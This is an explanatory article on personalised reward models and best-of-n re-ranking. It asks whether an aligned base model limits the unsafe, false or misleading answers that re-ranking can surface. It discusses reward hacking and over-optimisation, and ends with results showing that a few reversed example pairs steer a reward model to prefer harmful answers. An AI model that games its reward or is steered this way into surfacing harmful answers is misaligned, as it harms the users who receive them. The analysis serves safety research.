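# Can personalised reward models change the safety of aligned language models?

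## What is a personalised reward model, and how does it re-rank answers?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score. Developers train it on human judgements, so that the answers people prefer should score higher. They usually use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage that trains a language model to write answers that score well. They can also use it once the language model is finished, to pick the best of several drafts. In both uses, a standard reward model gives an answer the same score whoever is asking. A personalised reward model gives it different scores for different people, because its developers fit some part of it to each user's choices.

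Personalised reward models are attractive because people differ in how long or how blunt they like answers to be. But a person may also like flattery, or answers that the developer trained the language model not to give, and a reward model fitted to those tastes might rank such answers first. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes one of the simplest designs for a personalised reward model, and suggests in an appendix that the language model writing the drafts is itself a safeguard. How far that is true depends on what the scores measure and which drafts there are to choose from.

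### From ranked pairs to scores

Developers seldom ask people to give an answer a mark. The common practice is to show a person, called a rater, two answers to the same prompt and to record which one they prefer. One such record is a preference pair. To get from pairs to scores, most work in this area relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

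Here x is the prompt, y and y′ are the two answers, r is the score, and the left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers y to y′. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts r to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one and large when it scores well below.

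The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so a pair shows which answer a person likes better but very little about how strongly they prefer it. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* that the scores a model learns for different users may therefore be on very different scales. This complicates training one language model on many users' rewards, but it matters less when choosing among drafts, because only the order of one user's scores counts.

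The formula allows for raters who are sometimes inconsistent, but not for raters who want different things. In an example from Barreto and colleagues, 51% of an audience prefer the first of two answers to a subjective question and 49% prefer the second. A developer who uses one score for everybody can always show the first answer, which leaves 49% of people unhappy every time, or show each answer as often as people prefer it, which leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. A Bradley-Terry model that fits this split exactly gives the first answer a lead of only ln(0.51/0.49), or 0.04 points, even though every user may strongly prefer one of the answers.

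Barreto and colleagues use a game to describe what is lost by not knowing the user. Let z(h) be the probability that user h prefers the first answer. A player who must pick an answer before learning who the user is will pick the preferred one with probability at most max(E[z], 1 − E[z]), where E is the average over all users. A player who picks after learning who the user is can reach E[max(z, 1 − z)], which is never smaller. If 51% of users always prefer the first answer and 49% always prefer the second, the two values are 0.51 and 1. If instead every user would pick the first answer 51 times in 100, both values are 0.51 and knowing the user doesn't help. Personalisation therefore helps to the extent that users disagree with each other, rather than each being undecided.

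Poddar and colleagues use an example that recurs throughout this literature, in which one group likes detailed answers and another likes concise ones. A single Bradley-Terry model averages the two groups' preferences, and a language model trained on the average may satisfy neither group. They also cite earlier work on a worse possibility, in which a majority mildly prefers something that badly harms a minority and the shared score favours the majority's choice.

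### The reward-feature model

Barreto and colleagues' design splits the reward model into a large part that all users share and a very small part that belongs to one user. The shared part is a network that reads the prompt and the answer and returns a list of d numbers, φ(x, y). Each number is a reward feature, a learned score for some quality of the answer. The user's part is a list of d weights, w, one for each feature. The reward is the inner product of the two lists, meaning that the model multiplies each feature by the user's weight for it and adds up the results:

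r(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w_dφ_d(x, y)

A large positive weight means the user likes what the feature measures, a weight near zero means they do not care about it, and a negative weight means they dislike it.

Developers train the shared part on ordinary preference pairs, each with an anonymous label for the rater who ranked it. They start from a pre-trained language model, replace its final layer with d outputs, and train the network and every rater's weights together under the Bradley-Terry loss. They don't specify the features in advance, so training produces whichever d scores best account for the raters' choices, including choices the raters could not have explained. If d is too large, the model can become a separate reward model for each rater, with little that carries over to anyone else.

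A new user whose choices played no part in training then ranks a handful of pairs, the adaptation examples, while the developer keeps the network fixed. For each pair, the network computes the difference between the two feature lists, φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′), and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the weighted sum of those differences into a probability. Only the d weights are unknown, so fitting them is logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from known inputs. The problem is convex, so a fitting procedure cannot get stuck at a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. A new user can reweight the existing features but cannot add one, so the model cannot capture a taste that no combination of the d features expresses, however many pairs the user ranks.

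Barreto and colleagues analyse how well such a model generalises beyond the people who trained it. For m raters who each rank n pairs, they prove a bound on the gap between the average loss in the training data and the loss over the whole population of users. If m stays fixed, the bound levels off above zero however large n becomes, because more pairs from the same raters reveal nothing about other users. If m grows, the bound shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/√m. For a fixed total number of pairs, the bound is lowest with one pair per rater. According to the same analysis, when users all agree, a model that distinguishes between them gains nothing and will generally need more data.

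### Related designs

Two other groups developed nearly the same architecture at about the same time. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) introduces PReF, which uses the same weighted sum but has a more stable starting point for training and a procedure that picks the most informative pairs to show a new user. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) restricts the weights to non-negative numbers that sum to one, so a user can ignore a feature but cannot count it against an answer. Variational preference learning (VPL), the older method of Poddar and colleagues, uses an encoder network instead of a weighted sum. The encoder compresses the user's ranked pairs into a vector, which the reward network takes as an extra input.

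These groups have some evidence from real people. Bose and colleagues used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 participants from 75 countries talked with 21 language models. With fewer than four examples per new user on average, LoRe correctly predicted 71.0% of those users' remaining choices, against 61.0% for a single shared model and 58.2% for VPL. On a set of Reddit summaries ranked by paid workers, its advantage over the shared model was much smaller, 66.7% against 64.3%, even with 50 examples per new user. Shenfeld and colleagues had 28 volunteers rank 15 pairs each and then choose, in 15 further comparisons, between an ordinary answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o and a version adjusted to their tastes. The volunteers chose the adjusted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). Personalisation therefore helped with real users, but the size of the effect varied a good deal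 with the task, and the sample of volunteers was small.

A personalised reward model can also end up scoring answers the same way for every user. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that this can happen in VPL when the user vector carries no information. To check for it, they reversed every choice a user had made, creating an imaginary user with exactly opposite tastes, and fed both sets of choices to the encoder. The two vectors were almost the same in the failed models, while in the working models the average vector changed sign.

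*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weighted sum and learns good starting weights, which can be adjusted quickly to a new user from a few examples. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a reward model that first writes a description of the user and a scoring rubric in plain language, then grades the answers by that rubric.

### Choosing the best of n

The simplest way to use a personalised reward model is best-of-n selection, or re-ranking, which leaves the language model unchanged. The language model samples n candidate answers to the same prompt. The reward model scores each candidate for a particular user, and that user sees the one with the highest score.

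Suppose somebody asks how to get rid of mould in a bathroom before moving out, and the language model drafts four answers with the same sound advice to wash the surface, dry it and air the room. For simplicity, the answers have only two features, detail and chattiness, with invented values. Ana likes detail (weight 1.0) and dislikes chattiness (−0.5). Ben wants a short, friendly answer, so his weights are −1.0 for detail and 0.8 for chattiness.

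| Candidate | Detail | Chattiness | Score for Ana | Score for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: two plain sentences | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.55 | 0.40 |
| B: two friendly sentences | −0.6 | 0.7 | −0.95 | **1.16** |
| C: numbered steps with reasons, no chat | 0.9 | −0.4 | **1.10** | −1.22 |
| D: the same steps as a long, friendly letter | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.30 | −0.06 |

Ana gets C and Ben gets B. A reward model with the average of their weights, 0 for detail and 0.15 for chattiness, would rank D first, which is Ana's second choice and Ben's third. B and C come from the same four drafts and give the same advice.

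Barreto and colleagues tested their model on this kind of selection, with simulated users. To know exactly what each user wanted, they defined 13 features that a program can compute from the text, among them the length of the answer, the share of adverbs, and the share of words that are synonyms of a word in the prompt. A simulated user likes or dislikes each of the 13, which makes 8,192 possible users. The reward model was not given these features and had to learn its own from the choices of simulated raters, 60 by default, on UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts and answers with about 61,000 training pairs. It was built on Gemma 1.1 2B, a small Google model from 2024 with two billion parameters.

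The first test measured how often the adapted model identified which of two answers a new user prefers. Across 500 users held out from training, a version with 32 features was right about 71% of the time after 10 adaptation examples and 77% after 30, compared with 63% for a baseline that scores answers the same way for everyone. The 30-example figure is imprecise, with a 99% confidence interval of about eight points either way, but 90 examples gave 79% with a much narrower interval. After only five examples, the adapted model was right 59% of the time, so a user who stopped there would have done better with the baseline.

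Two comparisons help to explain where the gain comes from. In the first, the researchers took the baseline's internal features, which had been learned without telling raters apart, and fitted weights to them for each new user. Accuracy stayed at 63%, so the features seem to have to come from data that shows how raters disagree. In the second, they gave ten of a user's ranked pairs to Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, large general-purpose models of 2024, and asked for a prediction. The results were no better than chance. Barreto and colleagues suspect that these models relied on what they had learned in training about good answers in general, which has little to do with whether a user likes adverbs.

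For the re-ranking test, two larger models from 2024, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B, each wrote 20 answers to every test prompt, giving up to 40 candidates. The baseline and the reward-feature model, which had been adapted on 30 examples, each picked the answer it scored highest, and the simulated user's true preferences determined which pick was better. The personalised pick won more often than the baseline's, and its share of wins grew with the number of candidates. The paper reports this result in a chart. The percentages above measure accuracy on pairs, not how often re-ranking succeeds.

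The test suits the design because each simulated user's preference is an equally weighted sum of likes and dislikes, which is the form the model assumes. Real people's preferences may not take that form. Barreto and colleagues partly addressed this in a second experiment, where the users were publicly available reward models that other developers had trained on human preferences. They kept only the pairs on which at least three of these models disagreed with the majority. The reward-feature model matched or beat the baselines in most cases there too. All of this evidence comes from 2024 models, which are far less capable than the language models now in use. More important for safety, none of the 13 features measures whether an answer is true or harmful, so an answer with a dangerous mistake would have counted as a success if it had the right number of adverbs.

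### Aligned models and three kinds of failure

A language model is aligned, in the sense used here, if its developer has trained it after pre-training to follow instructions, tell the truth and decline harmful requests. Many papers reserve the term "base model" for a model without this training. In a discussion of re-ranking, it is more useful to call the aligned model that writes the candidate answers the base model, since the personalised score is applied to that model's answers. Alignment is a matter of degree. Some share of an aligned model's answers to a given prompt will still be failures, and this share is its residual failure rate.

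A failure can be one of three things, and the mould question has room for all of them.

- **Factual accuracy** is whether what the answer states is true. A candidate fails on it by claiming that mould grows only on dirty surfaces, so that airing the room makes no difference.
- **Ethical quality** is whether the answer treats people decently, including people outside the conversation. A candidate fails on it by advising the tenant to paint over the patch and tell the landlord that there was never any damp.
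- **Safety** is whether acting on the answer, or merely having it, could lead to serious harm. A candidate fails on it by recommending bleach mixed with an ammonia cleaner, a mixture that gives off toxic gas.

An answer can be factually correct, ethical or safe, but meeting one of these standards doesn't guarantee that it meets the others. Advice on hiding damp from a landlord can be accurate in every detail and still be unethical. Correct instructions for making a poison are unsafe to give to someone who has said whom it is for. Barreto and colleagues make their safeguard conditional on text that is "factually correct and ethical". This condition doesn't explicitly include safety, so safety has to be treated as part of ethics or added as a further condition.

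## How far does the base model limit what re-ranking can change?

The claim that the language model acts as a safeguard comes from Barreto and colleagues' appendix on broader impact. They first warn that a language model specialised to one person's preferences might behave in undesirable ways or flatter opinions the person already holds, which could polarise people and create echo chambers. Their proposed remedies include rubrics for data collection that separate genuine disagreement on subjective matters from denial of facts. As a technical remedy, they point to the language model itself, which can protect the user because the adapted reward model only modulates its output. If the language model writes factually correct and ethical text, then "the re-ranking primarily prioritises or de-prioritises aspects of a subjective nature", such as the style of the prose.

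### The safeguard argument

Re-ranking only picks from drafts that the base model wrote without knowing the user's weights. Suppose all four drafts about the mouldy bathroom give sound advice. A user who would prefer to be told that the landlord will never notice a coat of paint still gets sound advice, because no draft contains anything else. In general, if every draft is acceptable, the selected draft is acceptable too, whatever the scores are.

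If every candidate is acceptable, re-ranking will return an acceptable answer whatever the reward model prefers. This is true even if the developer fitted the reward model badly, or the user ranked the adaptation examples carelessly or with the aim of drawing out harmful answers. Training the language model on the personalised reward offers no such guarantee, because it changes the candidates themselves.

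The argument's first premise, that re-ranking adds no text, is true by construction. Its second, that the candidates are correct and ethical, is an empirical claim about a particular base model and prompt, which Barreto and colleagues state as a condition rather than a finding. They also hedge the conclusion with "primarily", which allows that some of what re-ranking changes may not be subjective, but they don't estimate how much.

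The experiments did not measure effects on accuracy, ethics or safety, because the researchers deliberately chose simulated tastes that are neither good nor bad. They considered using UltraFeedback's GPT-4 scores for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness, but those scores exist only for answers already in the dataset, and the re-ranking test needed features that a program could compute for newly written answers. The paper therefore offers only a conditional argument about those effects, so the next step is to work out what follows when the condition holds for most candidates but not all.

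### The limits on selecting a rare failure

Take a single prompt, and let p be the probability that one sample from the base model is a failure, in whichever sense one wants to check: factual, ethical or safety-related. The base model draws n candidates independently. The user can see a failure only if the pool contains at least one, and the pool contains none with probability (1 − p)^n. The user is certain to see a failure only if all n candidates are failures, which happens with probability p^n. So:

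p^n ≤ P(the user sees a failure) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^n

A reward model reaches the upper limit if it scores every failure above every sound answer, and the lower limit if it does the reverse. No reward model can take the result outside these limits.

The lower limit is negligible unless p is very high. Even if half of all samples were failures, 40 candidates would all be failures less than once in a trillion times. The upper limit is the one that matters for the safeguard, and the table gives it for three pool sizes: the four drafts of the mould example, the maximum of 40 that Barreto and colleagues used, and 256, which appears in research on heavy selection. The values are calculated from the formula, not measured in an experiment.

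| Failure rate of one sample (p) | Upper limit, n = 4 | Upper limit, n = 40 | Upper limit, n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.4% | 2.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 3.9% | 22.6% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 33.1% | 92.4% |
| 10% | 34.4% | 98.5% | over 99.9% |

While n × p is small, the upper limit is roughly n × p. With 40 candidates, a base model that fails once in 10,000 samples cannot show failures in more than about one in 250 answers, even if the reward model ranks failures highest. A base model that fails once in 100 samples could show them in a third of its answers. The safeguard argument is therefore close to right for the first model but could be badly wrong for the second. Also, p is the failure rate for a single prompt, and this rate can differ greatly between prompts.

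Including drafts from a less reliable model can remove most of the protection that a more reliable base model provides. Barreto and colleagues use a mixed pool, with 20 candidates from each of two models. If the models' failure rates per sample are p₁ and p₂, the upper limit on the failure rate after re-ranking such a pool is 1 − (1 − p₁)^20 × (1 − p₂)^20. If one model failed in 0.01% of samples and the other in 1%, the limit would be 18.4%, compared with 0.4% if the more reliable model wrote all 40 candidates.

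A similar limit applies to every individual answer. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probability that best-of-n selects a given answer y, assuming that no two answers have the same score. Let F be the probability that one sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻ the probability that it scores strictly lower. The difference F − F⁻ is the probability that the base model writes y itself. All n candidates score no higher than y with probability F^n, and all score strictly lower with probability (F⁻)^n. In the cases that make up the difference, y is the winner:

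P(y wins) = F^n − (F⁻)^n

The right-hand side equals (F − F⁻) multiplied by a sum of n terms, each at most 1, so re-ranking can make an answer at most n times as likely as it was. With 40 candidates, an answer the base model writes once in a million samples appears at most 40 times in a million, and an answer it never writes never appears.

Researchers more often describe the effect of re-ranking with a single number, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, they divide each answer's probability after re-ranking by its probability before, take the logarithm, and average the results over the answers that the re-ranked system shows. Several earlier papers gave the divergence for best-of-n as log n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is an upper bound and that the true value can be much lower. In their simplest counterexample, the language model has only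 two possible answers, both equally likely. The divergence then never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula gives 2.71 for 40 candidates and grows without limit as n increases.

A small divergence gives very little information about rare failures, although people often take it as a sign that the base model's abilities have largely survived. If the only change were a rise in the failure rate from 0.1% to 3.9%, the worst possible result with 40 candidates, the divergence would be only about 0.11. Conversely, knowing only that the divergence was at most 2.71 would not rule out a rise from 0.1% to 49%. For safety purposes, the limit to use is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the base model's failure rate and n is the number of candidates.

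### Which way the scores lean

Where the result falls between the limits depends on whether the reward model tends to score failures higher or lower than sound answers. If its scores are unrelated to whether an answer is a failure, the user sees failures at the base model's rate p, however many candidates there are.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows what a lean in either direction does. Suppose each candidate's score is a fixed part plus random noise from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. With this kind of noise, a candidate's chance of having the highest score is proportional to e raised to the power of its fixed part, and for two candidates that rule is the Bradley-Terry formula. Give every sound answer a fixed part of 0 and every failure a fixed part of d. If k of the n candidates are failures, the winner is a failure with probability

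k·e^d / (k·e^d + n − k)

With p = 1%, n = 40 and d = 2, the pool contains no failure in 67% of cases, so the lean has no effect. In 27% it contains exactly one, which is selected with probability 7.4 / (7.4 + 39), or 16%. Including the rarer pools with two or more failures, the total probability of selecting a failure is 6.1%. The next table repeats the calculation for other leans.

| Lean towards failures (d) | A failure outscores a sound answer in one pair | The user sees a failure (p = 1%, n = 40) |
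|---|---|---|
| +4 | 98% | 20.3% |
| +2 | 88% | 6.1% |
| 0 | 50% | 1.0% |
| −2 | 12% | 0.14% |

Re-ranking is about seven times safer than showing a single draft if the reward model ranks failures lower in most pairs, and about six times less safe if it ranks them higher just as often. Even the less safe result is far below the limit of 33.1%, which a reward model reaches only by ranking every failure first. The limits therefore describe the worst case, and a typical reward model could be well inside them.

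The Gumbel example may make large pools look safer than they are. With d = 2, the share of failures levels off at 6.9% however many candidates the base model writes, because the scores of failures and of sound answers have tails of the same shape. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) show what can happen when the tails differ. They study re-ranking behind a safety filter, a second model that discards the unsafe candidates it detects. Some unsafe answers get past the filter and are then ranked by score alongside the safe ones.

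In their toy version, safe answers have a true value of 0.8 and the unsafe answers that pass the filter have 0.2, so the reward model scores the unsafe ones lower on average. But its errors on unsafe answers are spread five times as widely. The share of shown answers that are unsafe rises from 2.3% with one candidate to 99.96% with 8,192, because the highest of thousands of scores nearly always comes from the group with the wider spread. The difference in average scores is therefore not enough to predict the result for a large pool.

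A low average error also doesn't rule out the worst case. Wachi and colleagues construct an example with two possible answers, where the unsafe one makes up a share ε of the samples. Re-ranking n candidates selects the unsafe answer with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^n, which is the upper limit. Yet the average errors of the reward model and the filter are both proportional to √ε, so they approach zero as the unsafe answer becomes rarer. An error confined to one answer in 10,000 hardly affects an average over all answers, but with enough candidates that answer will be among them and can be selected.

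In a version of the comparison with real models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an aligned model from 2024, generated 256 answers to each of 714 prompts from public tests of harmful behaviour. A filter, Llama Guard 3, removed the answers it classed as unsafe. Two publicly available reward models, Beaver and Skywork, then ranked the remaining candidates, and a separate classifier labelled each selected answer safe or unsafe. With one candidate, 9.1% of the selected answers were unsafe. With 256 candidates, the figure rose to 13.4% under Beaver and fell to 6.8% under Skywork.

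The candidates, the filter and the safety labels were the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the ranking. With 256 candidates, only unsafe answers passed the filter in 1.6% of cases, so neither reward model could have avoided showing one. These cases correspond in practice to the lower limit. In all other cases a safe answer was available. Unsafe answers ranked above an available safe one made up 11.7% of all answers shown under Beaver and 5.3% under Skywork. Neither reward model is personalised. Personalisation gives each user a different ranking, so the same base model could be safer for some users than for others.

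### Choosing among true answers

Suppose the base model meets the condition in full, so that every sentence in every candidate is true and none recommends anything unethical. The candidates can still differ in more than taste, because a reader can come away with a false belief from what an answer leaves out or puts first.

Suppose every draft answering the mould question recommends bleach, nine in ten warn against mixing it with an ammonia cleaner, and one in ten omits the warning to save space. The shorter drafts contain no false sentence, but selection works the same way for any property of an answer, whether or not it counts as a failure, so the bottom row of the first table applies here. The base model alone would omit the warning 10% of the time, but a user whose personalised reward model strongly favours answers without caveats could get a draft without it up to 98.5% of the time.

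This route to harm is more plausible than one that depends on false statements. Few people want to be told something false about bleach, but many prefer short answers, and personalised reward models are meant to learn such preferences. By default, Barreto and colleagues gave each simulated user a 30% chance of disliking long answers, and for those users, choosing a shorter answer counted towards success. The researchers did not record what the shorter answers left out.

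Emphasis can mislead in a similar way. Suppose the mould has come back for two reasons: a broken extractor fan that the landlord should have repaired, and laundry that the tenant dries indoors. Half the drafts open with the fan and half with the laundry, so a pool of 40 candidates will almost always contain both kinds. Re-ranking will give a tenant who likes to hear that the landlord is at fault a draft about the fan, and a landlord who asks the same question a draft about the laundry. Each answer is defensible on its own, but over many such questions each person will see mostly one side, instead of the mixture they would see without re-ranking. This could produce the echo chambers that Barreto and colleagues warn about, even if every answer meets their condition that the text be correct and ethical.

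One could reply that "correct" should apply to the whole answer, so an answer that misleads by omission isn't correct. The safeguard argument still holds under that definition, but its premise requires much more of the base model. The draft without the warning now counts as a failure, which raises the failure rate for the mould question from roughly zero to 10%. Users would see the same answers under either definition. The choice only affects whether we call the premise false or the conclusion incomplete.

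Some omissions are also harmless. A professional cleaner who has read the ammonia warning many times is right to want it left out, and any draft has to put something first. With personalisation, omissions follow the user's tastes instead of varying at random from answer to answer. Whether this does harm depends largely on what the user already knows, which may be hard to infer from a few ranked pairs.

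The safeguard works as intended when the base model puts the warning in every draft, because re-ranking then can't remove it, whatever the user prefers. Developers can therefore train the base model to always state the few facts that would be dangerous to omit.

### Selecting too hard

Re-ranking can choose poorly even when all the candidates are sound and the user's tastes are harmless, because the scores are imperfect. Over-optimisation means selecting so hard on an imperfect score that true quality falls while the score keeps rising. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, explain it by the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. Similarly, the highest-scoring candidate is often one whose score is too high, and a larger pool contains more candidates with large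 errors.

The standard early study is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). Human ratings at every step would have been expensive, so they used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people to label the training data for other reward models, called proxies. They then selected answers by the proxy's score and checked them against the gold score. Optimising too far against the proxy eventually made the gold score worse. Larger language models wrote better answers overall, but the gap between proxy and gold scores was about as large as for smaller ones, and the gold score peaked at about the same divergence from the original model. A more capable base model therefore did not, by itself, safeguard against over-optimisation, though the models tested were far weaker than today's.

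Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, supply a theory of when more candidates help. It uses two quantities. Coverage, C, measures how readily the base model produces the answers one would ideally want. If there is a single ideal answer and the base model writes it once in 20 samples, C is 20. The reward error, ε, is the typical (root-mean-square) difference between the reward model's score and the true quality over the base model's answers. With quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and leaving out constants, best-of-n falls short of the ideal by at most about

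C·log(1/ε)/n + ε·√n

As the pool grows, the term with n in the denominator shrinks because the pool is more likely to contain a very good answer, while the √n term grows because the pool also contains more answers with badly inflated scores. The best pool size balances the two terms and is proportional to (C·log(1/ε)/ε)^(2/3). If we ignore the logarithm, doubling the reward model's error makes the best pool about 37% smaller. The formula gives a worst-case guarantee, so actual losses may be smaller, but Huang and colleagues also prove that the loss does grow with √n in some cases.

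Their experiments had mixed results. Phi-3-Mini, a small language model from 2024, answered maths and science questions, and four public reward models each chose from 8,192 candidate answers per question. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, the smallest reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with the base model's unselected answers, while the largest raised it by 13.1%. On a harder set of maths problems, all four improved accuracy on average, though the smallest model's gain was within the margin of error. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that with standard best-of-n on GSM8K, accuracy typically rises at first and then falls as the number of candidates grows.

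A decline is not certain, though. Despite its name, the "Inevitability of Reward Hacking" theorem by Khalaf and colleagues allows four outcomes under certain assumptions about the selection method. As selection gets stronger, true quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout.

A personalised reward model is probably more exposed than a standard one. In the re-ranking test, each user's 32 weights were estimated from only 30 choices, and many different sets of weights usually fit so few choices. Barreto and colleagues make a similar point about adaptation with five examples or fewer, where many combinations of tastes could explain the same choices. The error in a candidate's score is the sum, over all features, of the error in each weight multiplied by the feature's value. It therefore tends to be largest for answers with extreme feature values, which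 are also the answers most likely to rank first.

The amount of preference data clearly matters for standard reward models, but its effect is gradual. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) compares reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 preference comparisons. The greatest true improvement that best-of-n achieves with each model roughly follows a + b·√(log M), where M is the number of comparisons and a and b are fitted constants. A 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only 40%.

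Thirty comparisons is far below that range, but extending the curve down to 30 would understate the reward-feature model, which has already learned its features from other people's choices. In the one direct test, the personalised model's picks won more often as the pool grew, which is mildly encouraging. But Barreto and colleagues counted wins against another imperfect reward model choosing from the same pool, so the personalised model could keep gaining on that baseline even after its own picks had stopped improving. A pool of 40 is also small compared with the thousands of candidates in the experiments of Huang and colleagues.

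## What does a reward model learn about safety and truth when it is adapted to one person?

Adapting a reward model to one person can change whether it tends to favour unsafe or false answers, even on subjects that person never ranked. Suppose someone ranks thirty pairs of answers about recipes and cover letters. The adapted model will also score answers about poisons or answers with invented statistics, and those scores depend on what the network learned earlier and how much of that the fitting can change.

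### The personalisation tax

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *When Personalization Meets Reality*. They first compared eight methods of predicting people's choices, two of which ignore who the user is. The other six include a separate reward model for each person, a language model that reads the person's three most relevant past choices before predicting the next one, and VPL. None of the eight uses a weighted sum, as the reward-feature model does.

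The three datasets differ in how much their users disagree. P-SOUPS has six simulated users with opposing tastes in expertise, informativeness and style. At least 30% of them disagree with the majority in 98% of pairs. In Reddit TL;DR, where five human annotators choose between summaries of Reddit posts, disagreement reaches that level in 27% of pairs. In PersonalLLM, where eight existing reward models serve as the users, it does so in only 16% of pairs, but at least one model's choice differs from the majority's in 87%.

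Personalisation helped most where users disagreed most. On P-SOUPS, the best method, which learns a vector for each user alongside a shared model, predicted 86% of choices, compared with 49% for a single shared model. On TL;DR, the same two methods predicted 68% and 64%.

To measure what is lost in exchange for such gains, Dong and colleagues took a reward model already trained for safety and reasoning, fitted it to individual users, and tested it again on RewardBench. RewardBench is a public collection of prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and a reward model's score is the share of pairs in which it ranks the better answer first. They call a drop in this score the personalisation tax. They also fitted one shared model to everybody's choices, which serves as a control.

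| Source of the choices | Reward model | Users' choices predicted | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Before fitting | 51–65% | 92% | 84% |
| P-SOUPS | One per user | 66% | 82% | 77% |
| P-SOUPS | Shared | 49% | 70% | 58% |
| PersonalLLM | One per user | 77% | 88% | 83% |
| PersonalLLM | Shared | 73% | 83% | 75% |
| TL;DR | One per user | 65% | 93% | 84% |
| TL;DR | Shared | 63% | 87% | 83% |

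Fitting a reward model to each user lowered the safety score by ten points on P-SOUPS and four on PersonalLLM. On TL;DR the score barely changed, but the fitted models also predicted the annotators' choices no better than the original model did.

Dong and colleagues summarise these results as a decline of up to 20% on safety and reasoning, but the individually fitted models lost about half that on safety. The only 20-point fall for these models was in ordinary chat, from 96% to 76% on P-SOUPS. The largest safety loss, 22 points, occurred in both the shared model and a "conditional" model that takes a user's ID as input along with the prompt. The conditional model predicted only 50% of choices correctly on P-SOUPS, so it had not learned to tell the users apart.

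The shared model lost more safety than the individual models on all three datasets. This is hard to reconcile with Dong and colleagues' conclusion that the damage comes from optimising for individual preferences. None of the P-SOUPS preferences concerns safety, so the loss looks more like forgetting, which is common when developers train a network on new material without continuing to train it on the old. The shared model probably forgot more because the users' pooled choices contradict each other, unlike one person's, so training on them changed the network without teaching it anything. Training a model for each user still loses the ten points compared with leaving the reward model alone, but on this evidence it preserves more safety than training one model on everybody's choices.

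Even the worst of these reward models ranked the safe answer first in 70% of pairs, so fitting weakened the preference for safe answers without reversing it. In the earlier Gumbel calculation, with a 1% failure rate and 40 candidates, a fall in accuracy from 92% to 82% would raise the share of shown answers that are failures from 0.09% to 0.23%. Both are well below the 1% failure rate of a single unselected draft. However, this assumes that the reward model does as well on an aligned language model's drafts as on RewardBench, which is doubtful. The RewardBench pairs have a clear right answer, whereas an aligned model's unsafe drafts occur despite its training and may look much like its safe ones.

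Reasoning is the closest the test comes to measuring truthfulness, but it is a weak proxy. A reward model can rank correct solutions to problems first and still rank a flattering false statement above an unwelcome true one.

The experiment has other limits. Two of the three datasets use simulated users who never contradict themselves, and the reward models date from 2023. Dong and colleagues report the RewardBench results as one figure per dataset, which could hide one user whose model declined far more than the others. They also didn't repeat the test for new users with only a few ranked pairs. On PersonalLLM, fine-tuning the shared model on 30 pairs from a new user lowered its accuracy on that user's choices from 74% to 71%, so fine-tuning may be a poor way to use so little data, regardless of its effect on safety.

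### Reversing the scores with a few examples

The simulated users in P-SOUPS had no preferences about safety. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, tested what happens when the examples are about safety and favour the wrong responses.

Hong and colleagues' reward model reads a user's ranked pairs of answers as text placed before the answer it scores, much as a chatbot reads the earlier messages in a conversation. Adapting the model to a person doesn't change its weights. In training, they put 1 to 16 example pairs before each new pair, so that the model learned to work out the standard behind the examples and apply it to the new pair.

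The safety test used SafeRLHF, a dataset of paired answers labelled for safety. The test was run once with the ordinary labels and once with every label swapped, so that the harmful answer counted as preferred in both the examples and the pairs to be judged.

| Example pairs given | Ordinary examples: safe answer ranked first | Reversed examples: harmful answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.9% | 54.8% |
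| 2 | 83.4% | 79.6% |
| 4 | 87.8% | 85.8% |
| 32 | 89.4% | 88.4% |

Two reversed pairs were enough to make the reward model rank the harmful answer first four times in five. Three ordinary reward models, which take no examples, ranked it first in 10% to 13% of pairs. After a single example, the new model still leaned slightly towards safe answers because ordinary examples had more effect than reversed ones, but from the fourth example on, the two kinds differed little in effect. The reversed model's preference for harmful answers, at 88%, is about as strong as the one that made failures six times as common as in a single draft in the earlier calculation.

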